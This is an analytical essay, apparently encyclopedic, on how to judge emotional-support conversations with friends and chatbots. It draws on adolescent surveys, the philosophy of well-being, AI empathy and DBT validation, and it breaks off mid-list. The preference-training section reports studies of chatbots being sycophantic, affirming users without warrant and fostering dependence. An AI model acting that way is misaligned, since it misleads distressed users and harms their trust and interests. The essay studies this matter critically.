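# When Feeling Better Counts as Quality in Emotional-Support Conversations

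## What is in dispute when a supportive conversation makes someone feel better?

An emotional-support conversation is one that a distressed person enters at least partly to feel better. The other party may be a friend, a therapist, a helpline volunteer or, increasingly, a chatbot. People who provide or study such conversations usually judge them by asking the distressed person how it went. The answer can be hard to interpret, because the person's relief is part of what they came for but may also raise their opinion of a reply that misled them. This difficulty hardly arises with tax advice, since a taxpayer's pleasure at the advice doesn't make it correct.

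*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Pediatrics*) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Respondents were asked whether they had ever turned to a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The weighted share who had was 19.2%, compared with 13.1% in the team's earlier survey, which was worded slightly differently. Of those in the 2025 survey who had sought advice this way, 42.8% did so at least monthly, and 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have gone to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health.

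The figure of 91.7% is less impressive than it looks, because two thirds of the users chose "somewhat helpful" and only 25.0% chose "very helpful". The only other answer was "not helpful", so someone who thought the chatbot had made no difference had no neutral option. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) included one when they surveyed pupils in England for *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*. Of the 580 users who answered, 55.9% called the support helpful, 31.4% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 12.8% unhelpful. The missing neutral option probably does not explain the whole gap between the two countries, since the English researchers also recruited differently and presented chatbots as one source of support among many.

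In their survey, Okechukwu and colleagues also found that 63.2% of the pupils who had used a chatbot for support wanted additional help from somewhere. Users with more symptoms of depression and anxiety were more likely to want it, but the researchers found no corresponding difference in how helpful users thought the chatbot had been. A pupil can say both that a chatbot helped and that they still need help, so asking about one is a poor substitute for asking about the other.

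McBain and colleagues warn that the high ratings may reflect flattery by the chatbots, and add that they did not try to assess the quality of the advice. In Hetter's CNN interview about the survey, *For better or worse, young people are turning to AI chatbots*, the emergency physician Leana Wen took the ratings to mean that young people generally liked the replies, which leaves open whether their symptoms eased or their lives went better afterwards. She compared this with medical care, where patients enjoy a friendly doctor but need accurate advice. The comparison works well for a question about medication, but less well for a teenager who turned to the chatbot because she was upset and felt less upset afterwards, since that relief may have been what she wanted.

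### Three things inside one rating

Suppose one of those respondents remembers a bad evening and ticks "very helpful". She may be reporting comfort, meaning that her distress eased during the conversation or just after it. She may be judging that the reply gave sound advice or a true explanation. Or her improved mood may have influenced that judgement, so that a reply which calmed her also seems accurate or wise. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one favourable impression influences other judgements.

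A *constitutive rating* records the benefit itself, as when someone reports that she felt comforted. An *evidential rating* is only a sign of some further quality, such as accuracy or later recovery, and it can be wrong about that quality. The two differ in what evidence could correct the person. A medical textbook can settle whether the chatbot was right about her medication, however calm she feels, but it has no bearing on whether the conversation calmed her.

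"Constitutive" and "evidential" describe what a person is reporting, not the form she fills in, so one tick under "helpful" can be both. The problem arises when her improved mood also affects how accurate she thinks the reply was. Her comfort, already rightly counted as comfort, is then counted again as if it were evidence of accuracy.

Constitutive ratings can also be inaccurate, because people are polite and misremember. The American respondents rated advice from any time in their past, possibly months after the feeling had gone. Whether comfort is always a benefit is a separate question with its own conditions.

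Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to advertise that patients feel better. In *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009), the US Food and Drug Administration recommended relying on patients' own reports for anything "best known by the patient". Under its guidance, reports that a symptom has improved support a claim about that symptom, but not a general claim that patients function better or are in a better psychological state. By this rule, the survey of adolescents supports the claim that most users felt helped, but a claim about their mental health would need a different measurement.

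Therapy researchers routinely measure client satisfaction and symptoms separately. Clients rate their satisfaction with the help they received on a questionnaire. To measure symptoms, researchers have clients complete a scored list of complaints, such as low mood or worry, at the start and again later. The change between the two scores is the symptom outcome.

Both instruments rely on what clients report, but the researcher asks about different things. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) had 1,805 American adults answer both kinds of question in one sitting. Four items on depression and anxiety gave each person a symptom score, with 6 or more indicating moderate to severe symptoms. Nine pairs of adjectives, including "useless–useful" and "satisfying–dissatisfying", gave a separate score for the person's attitude to seeking help from a chatbot or a professional.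 A respondent could score high on both, and only data can show how closely satisfaction and symptoms are correlated in therapy.

### The bereaved daughter

A woman's father has died. Before his death she had persuaded him to put off a hospital visit, and now, late in the evening, she asks whether it was her fault. She might put the question to a friend or to a chatbot. Here are three replies that she could get:

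- Reply A: nothing she did could have mattered.
- Reply B: guilt is common after a death, she acted on what she knew, and the medical question may have no answer.
- Reply C: a list of survival statistics.

Nobody knows whether reply A is true. Every line of reply C may be accurate, but statistics describe groups of patients and cannot show what would have happened to one man. She would probably rate reply C low that night. The low score would be right as a constitutive rating, because the list did not comfort her, but it would not be evidence about whether the statistics are accurate.

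Replies A and B are harder to separate. Both take her question seriously, avoid blaming her, and weaken the thought that she killed her father, so she might find them equally comforting and give each four out of five. Her judgement of their accuracy will not distinguish them much either, because reply A's fault is that it claims to know something nobody knows. She cannot check that claim at that hour, and may never be able to. If reply A calms her, it may even seem more authoritative, while reply B's admission that there may be no answer could strike her as evasive.

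Two replies can also get the same score for different reasons. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives two replies four points each. Reply A gets three points for comfort and one for spillover, while reply B gets two for comfort and two because she judged, on reflection, that it was honest. People do not add up their reactions this way, but anyone who sees only the total cannot tell whether she valued reply B's honesty or simply felt better.

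One way around this is to have someone other than the user judge the reply. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation of the Adolescent Mental Health AI* (2026), listed by RAND, an American research institute, describes a checklist of guideline-based content developed with clinicians' help. Researchers used it to score conversations between four chatbots and simulated adolescents with anxiety or depression. The chatbots covered less of the relevant content in severe cases than in moderate ones, a weakness that a young person in distress may well not notice. But a checklist only measures what a reply contains, and simulated adolescents cannot report whether it comforted them.

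### What happens to the ratings afterwards

When a friend gives reply A, the daughter's gratitude reaches only that friend, but approval of a chatbot's reply can change what the next person reads, because developers adjust chatbots by preference training. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters compare several candidate replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes replies of that kind more likely. If raters choose reply A over reply B slightly more often than not, the model drifts towards reply A. If they are indifferent, their choices don't move it towards reply B.

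It also matters who rates the reply. When the daughter herself presses a thumbs-up button, her approval is at least part of what makes the reply good. A paid rater who compares two replies to her message has not been bereaved and gets no comfort from either, so the rater's preference can only be evidence, a guess about what would comfort the daughter or be good for her.

The worry about this process is *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to affirm what a user thinks or does when the affirmation is not warranted. Reply A is a small example, since it affirms without grounds what the daughter hopes is true. Anderson and colleagues argue that preference training predictably produces sycophancy, because raters reward affirmation and models then fail to separate emotional support from endorsement of what the user believes. They call immediate satisfaction an incomplete and sometimes misleading proxy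 for what is valuable. "Misleading proxy" is a fair description of the part of a rating that serves as evidence, but less fair for comfort, which is not a proxy when it is what the person wanted. By defining well-being in terms of longer-run functioning "rather than merely improving momentary affect", they exclude most of that comfort before making their argument.

Experiments do suggest that approval and reliability can come apart, although the clearest recent example involves no emotional support. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model four different sets of instructions. They first tested each version with trivia-style questions while a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers. The version with orders to put accuracy first ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, and the version with orders to agree 8.7%. Then 200 people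 each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and rated it out of five:

| Average rating by participants | Accuracy-first version | Default version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 |

Participants are the authority on their own satisfaction, but trust is a judgement about the assistant, and they placed less trust in the version that stayed more accurate under pressure. This would be expected if a pleasant exchange made an assistant seem more reliable, but the experiment does not show that it did. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants never saw the difference in accuracy. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone along with how much it agreed, and participants may have disliked the cooler tone.

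Naveed and Fain also found that the two deliberately sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default one, which was already fairly agreeable, so flattery may not always raise scores. If something similar holds for grief, reply A might gain nothing over a warm version of reply B.

Users can show approval by returning to a model as well as by rating it highly. In the two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who had talked with a sycophantic model rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than the other participants did. A company that counts return visits would consider that a success.

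Users disagree about what they are getting. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), an interview study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, reports that some participants liked that a chatbot could "validate" their emotions, often because they lacked comparable support from people around them. Another participant complained that it "only tells you what you want to hear". Both may be describing the same behaviour accurately. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, found that some had stopped treating its feedback as meaningful after noticing that it would back any position. The same reasoning applies to the daughter. She may sleep better after reading reply A, but if the chatbot would give that reply to every bereaved child, including one whose father an earlier hospital visit would have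 saved, it has told her nothing about her own father.

Measuring sycophancy is harder than defining it, because somebody has to decide which affirmations are warranted. Researchers often count affirmations instead. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) opens with the usual definition, unwarranted agreement, but its experiments use a broader one, "active affirmation of user views and reasoning". The broader definition is reasonable for studying how affirmation affects people, but it would be too imprecise for judging whether a supportive reply is good. Reply B also affirms something, that the daughter acted on what she knew, so a count of affirmations could include it along with reply A.

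## When is comfort itself the benefit?

A reply can be accurate whatever anyone feels about it, but it cannot be comforting unless it would comfort somebody. Being funny works similarly, since a joke that could amuse nobody would not be a funny joke. Philosophers call such qualities *response-dependent*: a thing has them because of how suitable people respond to it in suitable conditions. The schema is:

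> x is F if and only if suitable people would respond to x with R in suitable conditions.

Colour often serves as the model for response-dependence. The encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories* explains that the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989 for concepts such as red, where something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A red car may look brown under a street lamp and still be red. So a person can be wrong about a colour even though colour depends on how things look.

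Johnston's own subject was value, and he, Smith and Lewis each contributed a paper to *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) on whether it depends on our responses in a similar way. They did not fully agree. Smith describes a dispositional theory as one that analyses value in terms of a disposition to take a favourable attitude to something under suitable conditions. Lewis proposes that something is valuable exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions (*Dispositional theories of value*, reprinted 1999).

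Most of the difficulty lies in the words "value", "ideal" and "we", which Lewis discusses in turn. For him, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker doesn't value a cigarette he wishes he didn't crave. Conditions are ideal when someone imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible. Lewis calls his theory subjective because it rests on our attitudes, but he denies that thinking something valuable makes it so. On his view, people can be mistaken about the quality of support even if it is "subjective", though they often use the word as if they couldn't be.

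An ordinary person's response is enough to make a reply comforting. If the bereaved daughter from the earlier example reads a reply, understands it and feels her distress ease, the reply comforted her, even if she isn't calm, wise or medically trained. People differ, and Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, asks what a dispositional theorist should do if it turns out that we are not all disposed to respond alike. For comfort, the theorist has a fairly easy answer, which is to specify whom the reply comforts. Reply C, the list of survival statistics, might comfort a bereaved actuary and upset the daughter without contradiction.

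Whether support counts as good may depend on how an informed recipient would respond to it. The recipient could be the same daughter, still grieving, who now knows that nobody can tell whether an earlier hospital visit would have saved her father. She might feel talked down to by reply A, which assured her that nothing she did could have mattered, and prefer reply B, which admitted that the medical question may have no answer. But she might equally say that on that night she wanted somebody to tell her it wasn't her fault, and the schema allows that answer.

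People can lack desire as well as information. Smith discusses the philosopher Michael Stocker's observation that people worn down by illness, apathy or despair can see perfectly well what is good and feel no desire for it. A depressed person may read a kind and accurate reply and feel nothing, so her low rating would be poor evidence that the reply was bad support.

*Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* (Lillehammer, 1999) describes a view on which people's reasons depend on how they would respond in favourable circumstances. This gives a lot of power to whoever decides which circumstances are favourable. If a developer decides that they include being calm and having read the clinical guidelines, replies that follow the guidelines will do well more or less by definition. And if "favourable" only means "likely to make people recognise good support", the definition of good support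 is circular.

The philosopher Jeremy Randel Koons distinguishes accounts on which an action is right if it would elicit a certain response from accounts on which it must merit that response. Reply A, for example, might elicit gratitude from nearly everyone, including people who know the facts. Whether it merits gratitude depends on its honesty and kindness, so finding more grateful people would not settle the question.

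### Comfort that rests on a false belief

Now suppose reply A is false, and doctors could have saved the father if he had gone to hospital when he first wanted to. The daughter never finds out, and she sleeps. Whether the reply did her good depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers give three main kinds of answer.

Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters in itself. For them, comfort from a false belief is worth as much as equally pleasant comfort from a true one. They can still object to reply A because it risks more pain later, for instance if she reads the medical notes.

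Desire theorists hold that someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so their verdict on reply A depends on what the daughter wanted. If she wanted to feel less guilty, she got that, but if she wanted to know whether it was her fault, she now only believes that she knows. Desire theorists also disagree about uninformed desires. Murphy (1999) contrasts a simple theory, which counts the desires people actually have, with theories that count the desires they would have if they knew more, and notes that information is the condition theorists have most often added. If the daughter says she just wants someone to tell her it wasn't her fault, a simple theorist counts that desire as she states it. An informed-desire theorist asks whether she would still want this if she knew that nobody could honestly say it.

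On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are common entries, and pleasure is often included too. A theorist who lists both pleasure and knowledge would say that reply A gave the daughter one good thing and deprived her of another. The lists don't include a way to weigh these goods, such as better sleep against the truth about her father's death.

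Anderson and colleagues, who argue for training chatbots on users' well-being, lean towards this last tradition without committing to it. They cite Aristotle on flourishing through virtuous action and Martha Nussbaum on fulfilling one's human potential. They also point out that pain can accompany well-being, as it does for a woman in labour or an athlete pushing for a personal record. These examples are fair, but in both the pain comes with something the person wants. A daughter lying awake with guilt may gain nothing from it, so the examples give little reason to discount her relief.

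The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. If experience were all that mattered, you should plug in for life. Nozick expected readers to refuse and concluded that we also want to do things and to be a certain sort of person. Similarly, the daughter presumably wants her friend's forgiveness, not only a convincing imitation of it.

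Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine because they fear it would break down or because they are attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Nearly half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. Hedonists can also accept that people care about more than experience but deny that everything they care about is good *for them*. For example, a father who refuses the machine because his children need him is choosing their welfare over his own.

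The machine is an imperfect comparison for a supportive conversation because it replaces a whole life, while reply A eases one night. Many people will take a sleeping pill even though they would refuse to enter the machine.

L. W. Sumner tries to keep what is attractive in hedonism without endorsing life in the experience machine. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that a person's welfare consists in her being happy with her life, provided that this happiness is informed and autonomous. It is informed unless she lacks information that would change her own view of how her life is going, so some of her beliefs can be false. Sumner considers a woman whose partner has deceived her for years. On finding out, she might decide that the happy years were worth nothing, or she might be glad to have had them, and he leaves that judgement to her. Her happiness is autonomous if she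 judges her life by her own standards, rather than by standards that result from manipulation or from circumstances that taught her to expect very little.

On this view, reply A's comfort counts towards the daughter's welfare unless the truth would change her mind about it. Sumner consults her opinion because it is her life, and an opinion she formed without a fact she cares about is a less reliable guide to what she thinks of that life. That holds even though, as a hedonist will point out, she never learns the truth and so never changes her mind or feels a loss. Sumner's view also suits supportive conversation better than a flat rule about truth would, since it lets people differ in how much they want to know.

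### Being understood as well as feeling understood

The daughter may want somebody to see why she feels guilty, which is different from wanting relief or information. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) describes empathy as an emotionally charged way of imagining another person's perspective. Its special product is "humane understanding", a direct grasp that the other person's emotion makes sense. Bailey argues that people deeply need others to understand them in this way, so being understood is good for them in itself and not only for what it leads to. Someone who tries to understand is responding to that need, so Bailey regards empathy as already a way of caring, not just a source of kind acts.

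If she is right, felt validation can be mistaken in a way that comfort cannot. The daughter might feel understood by a friend who skimmed her message and sent a stock phrase. She might also go to bed feeling alone because a friend who understood her completely couldn't find the words to show it.

Hunger suggests that a need is different from the feeling that comes with it, since a starving man still needs food after a drug removes his appetite. This is a reason to doubt the hedonist's claim that the need to be understood matters only because satisfying it feels good. The comparison is not decisive, because anyone can see what starvation does to a body, but it is much harder to say what the daughter lacks if she feels understood, and keeps feeling so, but isn't. The friend who understood and said nothing raises a related doubt. If his understanding did her good at all, it is odd that no one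 would call it support until she found out about it.

Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, reads Bailey as requiring the empathiser to feel some emotion and then make sense of the other person's emotion. If a chatbot has no feelings, it cannot understand her in this sense, however apt its words.

Sotala (2024), in *You can validly be seen and validated by a chatbot*, defends a more modest benefit, which is learning that your words make sense to something other than yourself, whether or not it feels anything. Suppose you mention A and B, and the other party brings up C, which you already connect with both. Your words must have conveyed some of what you meant, since otherwise they would probably have led to an unrelated idea. The evidence is stronger if the other party also points out a connection, D, that you had never noticed but immediately recognise as right. For example,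 the daughter might write about the postponed visit and the hospital, and the chatbot might ask whether she keeps replaying the conversation in which she talked her father out of going. If she does, she has learned that her words made sense to the chatbot.

How much the daughter has learned from the chatbot's guess depends on how hard the guess was. Most bereaved people replay a last conversation, so a chatbot could ask about it without having picked up much from her message. Sotala also goes too far in *You can validly be seen and validated by a chatbot* by arguing that, because the model was trained on the writings of real people, a good match between its concepts and the user's suggests that her beliefs fit reality. This doesn't hold for guilt, because many bereaved people write that they should have acted sooner. A model would therefore match the daughter's self-blame easily, whether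 or not she had any part in her father's death.

### Does the comforter have to care?

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks that something essential is missing when a machine does the comforting. Her article *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) notes that people welcome empathic messages written by AI until they learn that an AI wrote them. Steigman (2025), in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, reports that labeling messages as AI-written had a similar effect in nine later studies. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote Perry's two explanations to dispute them. The first is that knowing an AI produced the words destroys any sense that somebody shares one's pain or joy. The second is that human empathy is demanding and limited, so receiving it is a sign that one matters to the giver, whereas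 an AI spends no time or emotion on anyone in particular.

In Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*, Perry accepts that chatbots can express an understanding of someone's perspective and signal a wish to help. But she says a chatbot that claims to feel a person's pain is "just faking it".

Her point about time and effort explains why the daughter would be moved by a friend who stayed on the phone until two in the morning. But it isn't clear that the daughter values the time and effort themselves. A friend who finds listening easy is no worse a friend, and the long call matters mostly because it shows that he cares. Tagesson and Stenseke make a similar point using an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug a member of another group. They suggest that the people being hugged would hardly have valued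 the hug less if they had known about the lesson.

Their main objection is that the value of empathy does not depend on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy has value even if the child thinks it is fake, and therapy does not become worthless because some people distrust psychologists. This seems right, but it creates a problem for their own case, because it also implies that a user's belief that a chatbot cares can't make it care.

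Tagesson and Stenseke also expect people's attitudes to AI to soften. They cite an experiment in which researchers led participants to believe that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none, and those in the "caring" group found it more empathic. This is mixed support for artificial empathy, because it suggests that telling people that software cares can make them perceive care, which is what someone worried about counterfeit comfort would fear. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that AI may never share feelings, and they consider this a more legitimate reason for doubt than the attitudes of the people who receive its replies.

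Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), ask when AI's expressions of empathy help people feel understood and cared for, rather than whether AI can be empathic. They list several advantages of AI, including that ChatGPT did not tire or favour one social group over another when they tried it, and that people often disclose more to a machine because they are less afraid of being judged. They suggest that people may feel cared for by a chatbot even when they know it is a simulation, much as television viewers become absorbed in characters they know are invented.

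Inzlicht and colleagues set a firm condition that users be told the empathy comes from an AI, since hiding this would be "dishonest and manipulative". They also worry that people used to tireless sympathy might come to find human sympathy grudging, and that an AI that empathises unconditionally might validate someone's wish to exploit a partner. Their evidence was thin on how recipients themselves react, which they call the more central question. In one study they rely on, licensed health professionals rated the replies that ChatGPT and doctors had given to patients' questions.

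So Perry and her opponents are partly arguing about different things, since a person can feel cared for when nobody cares. Inzlicht admits, in what appears to be his own comment on his blog, that feeling cared for and being cared for may be hard to separate. He writes that perhaps people will only feel cared for if they think the other party is able to care, in which case his article should not have sidestepped the question.

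If the daughter felt better on reading that guilt is common after a death and that she acted on what she knew, a leaflet could have given her the same benefit, because those statements are true and useful whether or not anyone cares about her. But if she felt better because someone was sorry for her, the comfort depends on there being someone who is. Most good replies from friends offer both kinds of comfort, while a chatbot giving reply B can honestly offer only the kind a leaflet could.

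### Four conditions for counting comfort as quality

Each of these arguments suggests a condition that comfort might have to meet before it counts in a reply's favour:

- **Sought:** the person came for comfort.
- **No falsehood:** the comfort does not depend on a false belief.
- **Survives disclosure:** it would survive the person's learning how it came about.
- **No greater cost:** it does not cost the person something they value more.

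The daughter has years ahead of her in which a bad reply could do damage. A case with no later outcome to protect helps show whether comfort matters apart from such effects. A frightened man in a hospice has a day to live and asks whether his estranged son is coming. The nurse knows the son has refused, but she tells the man his son is on the way, and the man dies calmly that night. Anderson and colleagues want developers to measure outcomes over days, weeks or longer. Those measurements would capture almost nothing about this man, though his last evening can still go better or worse.

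| Condition | Reply A (nothing she did mattered) | Reply B (there may be no answer) | The nurse's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought | Partly: she also wanted an answer | Partly | Partly: he wanted his son |
| No falsehood | Nobody knows | Met | Not met |
| Survives disclosure | Probably not | Mostly | Almost certainly not |
| No greater cost | Depends on how much she wants the truth | Probably met | Not met if he would have used the time differently |

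Being *sought* is neither necessary nor sufficient for comfort to count as a benefit. If the dying man is too proud to ask for anything and the nurse sits down and takes his hand, the comfort does him good even though he didn't seek it. The daughter did want comfort, but the comfort in reply A depends on a pretence of knowledge. Seeking is still a useful clue to what a person wants, because it separates her from someone who only wants to know the right dose of a medicine and would happily do without the sympathy.

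*No falsehood* misses what is wrong with reply A, although it looks stricter. If the father's illness happened to be untreatable, reply A would be true and would pass, but it would still be a guess. The condition can also exclude too much. Suppose the dying man prays with a chaplain and both are sure that he will see his late wife again. If there is no afterlife, his comfort rests on a false belief, but it would be strange for the worth of their conversation to depend on a fact that nobody at the bedside could check. Or suppose he becomes confused and takes the nurse for his sister, having told the staff while he was lucid not to correct him if that happened. His comfort then depends on an error that he agreed to in advance.

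What sets reply A and the nurse's lie apart from the chaplain is that the speaker claims more than she knows or believes. A condition about honest speech therefore does better here than one about true belief. (Whether a statement that validates someone's feelings can itself be false is a separate question.)

*Survives disclosure* comes closest to Sumner's view. It handles the nurse's lie well, because the man would be appalled to learn why she told it. It also gives a sensible mixed result for a chatbot's version of reply B. If the daughter thought a person wrote the reply and then learns that a model did, the information about guilt still helps her, but she loses any sense that someone was sorry for her.

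As stated, though, the condition is too strict. Suppose the nurse takes the man's mind off his pain by getting him to talk about football. The distraction may stop working once he thinks about what she is doing, but that hardly matters, because he wouldn't object to it. The condition should require that his approval of being comforted that way would last, even if the comfort wouldn't. With this change, the cases of the football talk and the mistaken sister both pass, and the lie about his son still fails.

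Hedonists have their strongest case here, because the man will never find out and no later pain can offset the calm. A nurse who told the lie could reasonably say that she made his last hour less frightening, and she would be right. But the man asked about his son because his son mattered to him, and she would have decided on his behalf that it no longer mattered whether the answer was true.

It is also unclear whether dying people would approve of comfort from a machine. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) notes that its experiments did not measure how much participants needed empathy, and suggests that people in palliative care might be more reluctant to accept it from an AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* lists physical presence and shared vulnerability among the things that may remain uniquely human. Both matter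 a great deal in a hospice. Still, the psychologist Desmond Ong says in the same article that an AI will answer at length at two in the morning, when there may be no nurse free to sit down.

Even the revised condition has trouble when the thing people approve of has shaped their approval. After months with a chatbot that agrees with everything, someone might say she knows it flatters everybody and she doesn't mind. Sumner's autonomy requirement is meant for such cases, but applying it means telling her that her opinion about her own comfort doesn't count, which is awkward. Anderson and colleagues try to avoid this by having users choose a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them, and letting them overrule its objections. This respects the user's choice, but earlier flattery may still have influenced it.

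The *no greater cost* condition helps to judge a reply as a whole but does not decide whether the comfort in it counts. If the nurse's lie kept the dying man from dictating a letter to his son, the letter may well have been worth more to him than a calm evening. The calm was still good for him, even if the loss outweighed it, as the harm of a cigarette outweighs its pleasure.

This view also has a counterexample. Suppose the daughter believes she deserves to suffer and values her penance more than her sleep. Reply B would then weaken the guilt she wants to keep, yet few people would conclude that she was better off without that reply. The natural fix is to count only what she would value if she were calmer and knew the facts. But that brings back the informed responder, along with the problem of who decides how calm and well informed she has to be.

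## How does validating a feeling differ from agreeing with the person?

A friend trying to comfort the bereaved daughter might tell her that her guilt makes sense, probably meaning that anyone in her place would feel it. But the daughter already suspects that she caused her father's death, so she could easily hear the remark as confirmation that she did. Therapists call what the friend was attempting *validation*, and they carefully distinguish it from agreement.

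The standard definition comes from Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT). According to her 1993 treatment manual and a 1997 chapter, *Validation and Psychotherapy*, a therapist validates a client by communicating that the client's responses "make sense and are understandable" given her life and situation. Those responses include thoughts and actions as well as feelings. Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues explain in *The Power of Invalidating Communication* (2016) that Linehan thought empathy was necessary for validation but not sufficient, since a listener can understand someone completely and never show it.

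By this definition, reply A, which assured the daughter that nothing she did could have mattered, is hardly validating, because it contradicts what she feels even though it agrees with what she hopes. A reply can therefore be sycophantic and still fail to validate. Well-meaning doctors can make a similar mistake. Greville-Harris and colleagues cite research in which doctors' assurances that there was no underlying disease left patients feeling that nobody had taken their problem seriously.

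A listener can validate a feeling without agreeing with the person. *Six Levels of Validation*, a short handout based on Linehan's scheme, gives the example of a client who complains that her therapist doesn't like her. The suggested reply is that she seems to feel unaccepted by her therapist. This takes her hurt seriously but leaves open whether the therapist dislikes her.

### Six ways to validate someone

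Linehan divides validation into six levels. Linehan, in *Levels of Validation*, a recorded talk, advises therapists to teach the skill to their clients as well, because clients also need to validate other people. The daughter might hear lines like these:

| Level | What the listener does | What the daughter might hear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paying attention | Listens, and shows it | "What did he say when you suggested waiting?" |
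| 2. Accurate reflection | Restates what she said without judging it | "You keep going back to the day you talked him out of it. Is that right?" |
| 3. Saying the unsaid | Guesses at something she hasn't mentioned | "I wonder if you're afraid that your brother blames you." |
| 4. Past causes | Explains her response by her history or biology | "You looked after him for years and you've barely slept. Of course it feels like something you should have prevented." |
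| 5. Present circumstances | Treats her response as normal in her situation | "Most people who had put off that visit would be asking the same question." |
| 6. Radical genuineness | Treats her as an equal who can hear the truth | "I don't know if going earlier would have saved him, and I won't pretend to." |

Someone who pays attention and accurately reflects a person's guilt makes no claim about whether the guilt is justified. Guessing at what the person hasn't said is riskier because the guess may be wrong, so the handout recommends phrasing it as a question and watching how the person reacts.

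A feeling can be mistaken even when past events explain it. The handout's example is a woman who is frightened to go to work because her boss has the same haircut as her ex-husband. The resemblance explains her fear, but the boss may be harmless. A listener can tell her that her fear is understandable without agreeing that the boss is dangerous.

Radical genuineness may even require disagreement. According to the handout, the listener should not condescend or treat the person as too fragile to handle reality. By that standard, part of the trouble with reply A is a lack of respect, since whoever gives it has decided that the daughter cannot bear to hear "I don't know".

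### Validate only what is valid

Linehan says a therapist should validate only what is valid. A person's response can be valid because the facts support it or because it is an effective way to get what they want. People want several things at once, so the same act may be valid for one aim but not another.

Suppose the daughter has left the hospital's letters unopened for weeks. Putting each one in a drawer spares her a miserable evening, so the avoidance is valid if she wants less distress tonight, but invalid if she also wants to learn what happened to her father. A friend could tell her he understands why she can't face the letters and offer to open them with her on Sunday. That would validate her dread without endorsing the avoidance. If he told her she didn't need to open them at all, he would be agreeing with it.

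The rule is less strict than it looks, because nearly anything a distressed person does, including taking heroin, is effective for some aim, usually feeling better quickly. A therapist who tells a patient that her drug use makes sense has said something true but incomplete. The patient may also need to hear which aim the drug use serves and which it defeats.

The Carlat Report's *Wounded Healers* recounts a version of this objection from Linehan's critics, who complained that telling a patient her suicidal thoughts make sense, given all she has been through, could reinforce them. The remark explains the thoughts without recommending that she act on them, but the critics have a point about how a desperate person might hear it. A therapist would be wise to add that her pain is understandable and that suicide is not the way to end it. Beyond offering understanding, DBT makes reducing immediately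 life-threatening behaviour its first goal, as Dimeff and Linehan explain in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Abusers* (2008).

Dimeff and Linehan also describe how the therapy came to combine acceptance with pressure to change. When therapists concentrated on change, many suicidal patients felt criticised, and they shut down or stormed out. When therapists encouraged patients to accept and tolerate their distress, patients thought the therapists were ignoring or minimising their suffering, and they reacted with rage or hopelessness. Patients experienced both approaches as invalidating. Acceptance alone may have felt invalidating because someone who hears only that her misery is understandable may conclude that nobody will help her with it.

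Dimeff and Linehan's advice on drug lapses shows that DBT therapists do not treat every painful feeling as something to soothe. After a lapse, the therapist helps the patient work out what led to it and repair the harm she did to herself and others. The repair is partly meant to deal with what they call "justified guilt". If a patient's guilt is justified, telling her that everybody feels guilty sometimes would not address the harm behind it.

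### Three meanings of "your guilt makes sense"

In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson help to explain what "justified" means here. They argue that an emotion presents its object as having a certain quality. Fear presents something as dangerous, and guilt presents one's own conduct as wrong. The emotion is *fitting* if its object really has that quality. An emotion can also be the right kind but too strong, as when someone is terrified of a minor danger.

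D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is kind, useful or morally good to feel. A cruel joke may be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. Concluding that it isn't funny because one shouldn't laugh is what they call the moralistic fallacy. People who comfort others often make a related mistake when they say "stop torturing yourself, it wasn't your fault" as if the second half followed from the first. The daughter's guilt may be ruining her sleep, which is a good reason to help her with it but isn't evidence about what she did.

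So when a friend says "your guilt makes sense", the friend could be making any of these claims:

- *Her guilt is understandable.* This is true if something in her history or situation explains why she feels it.
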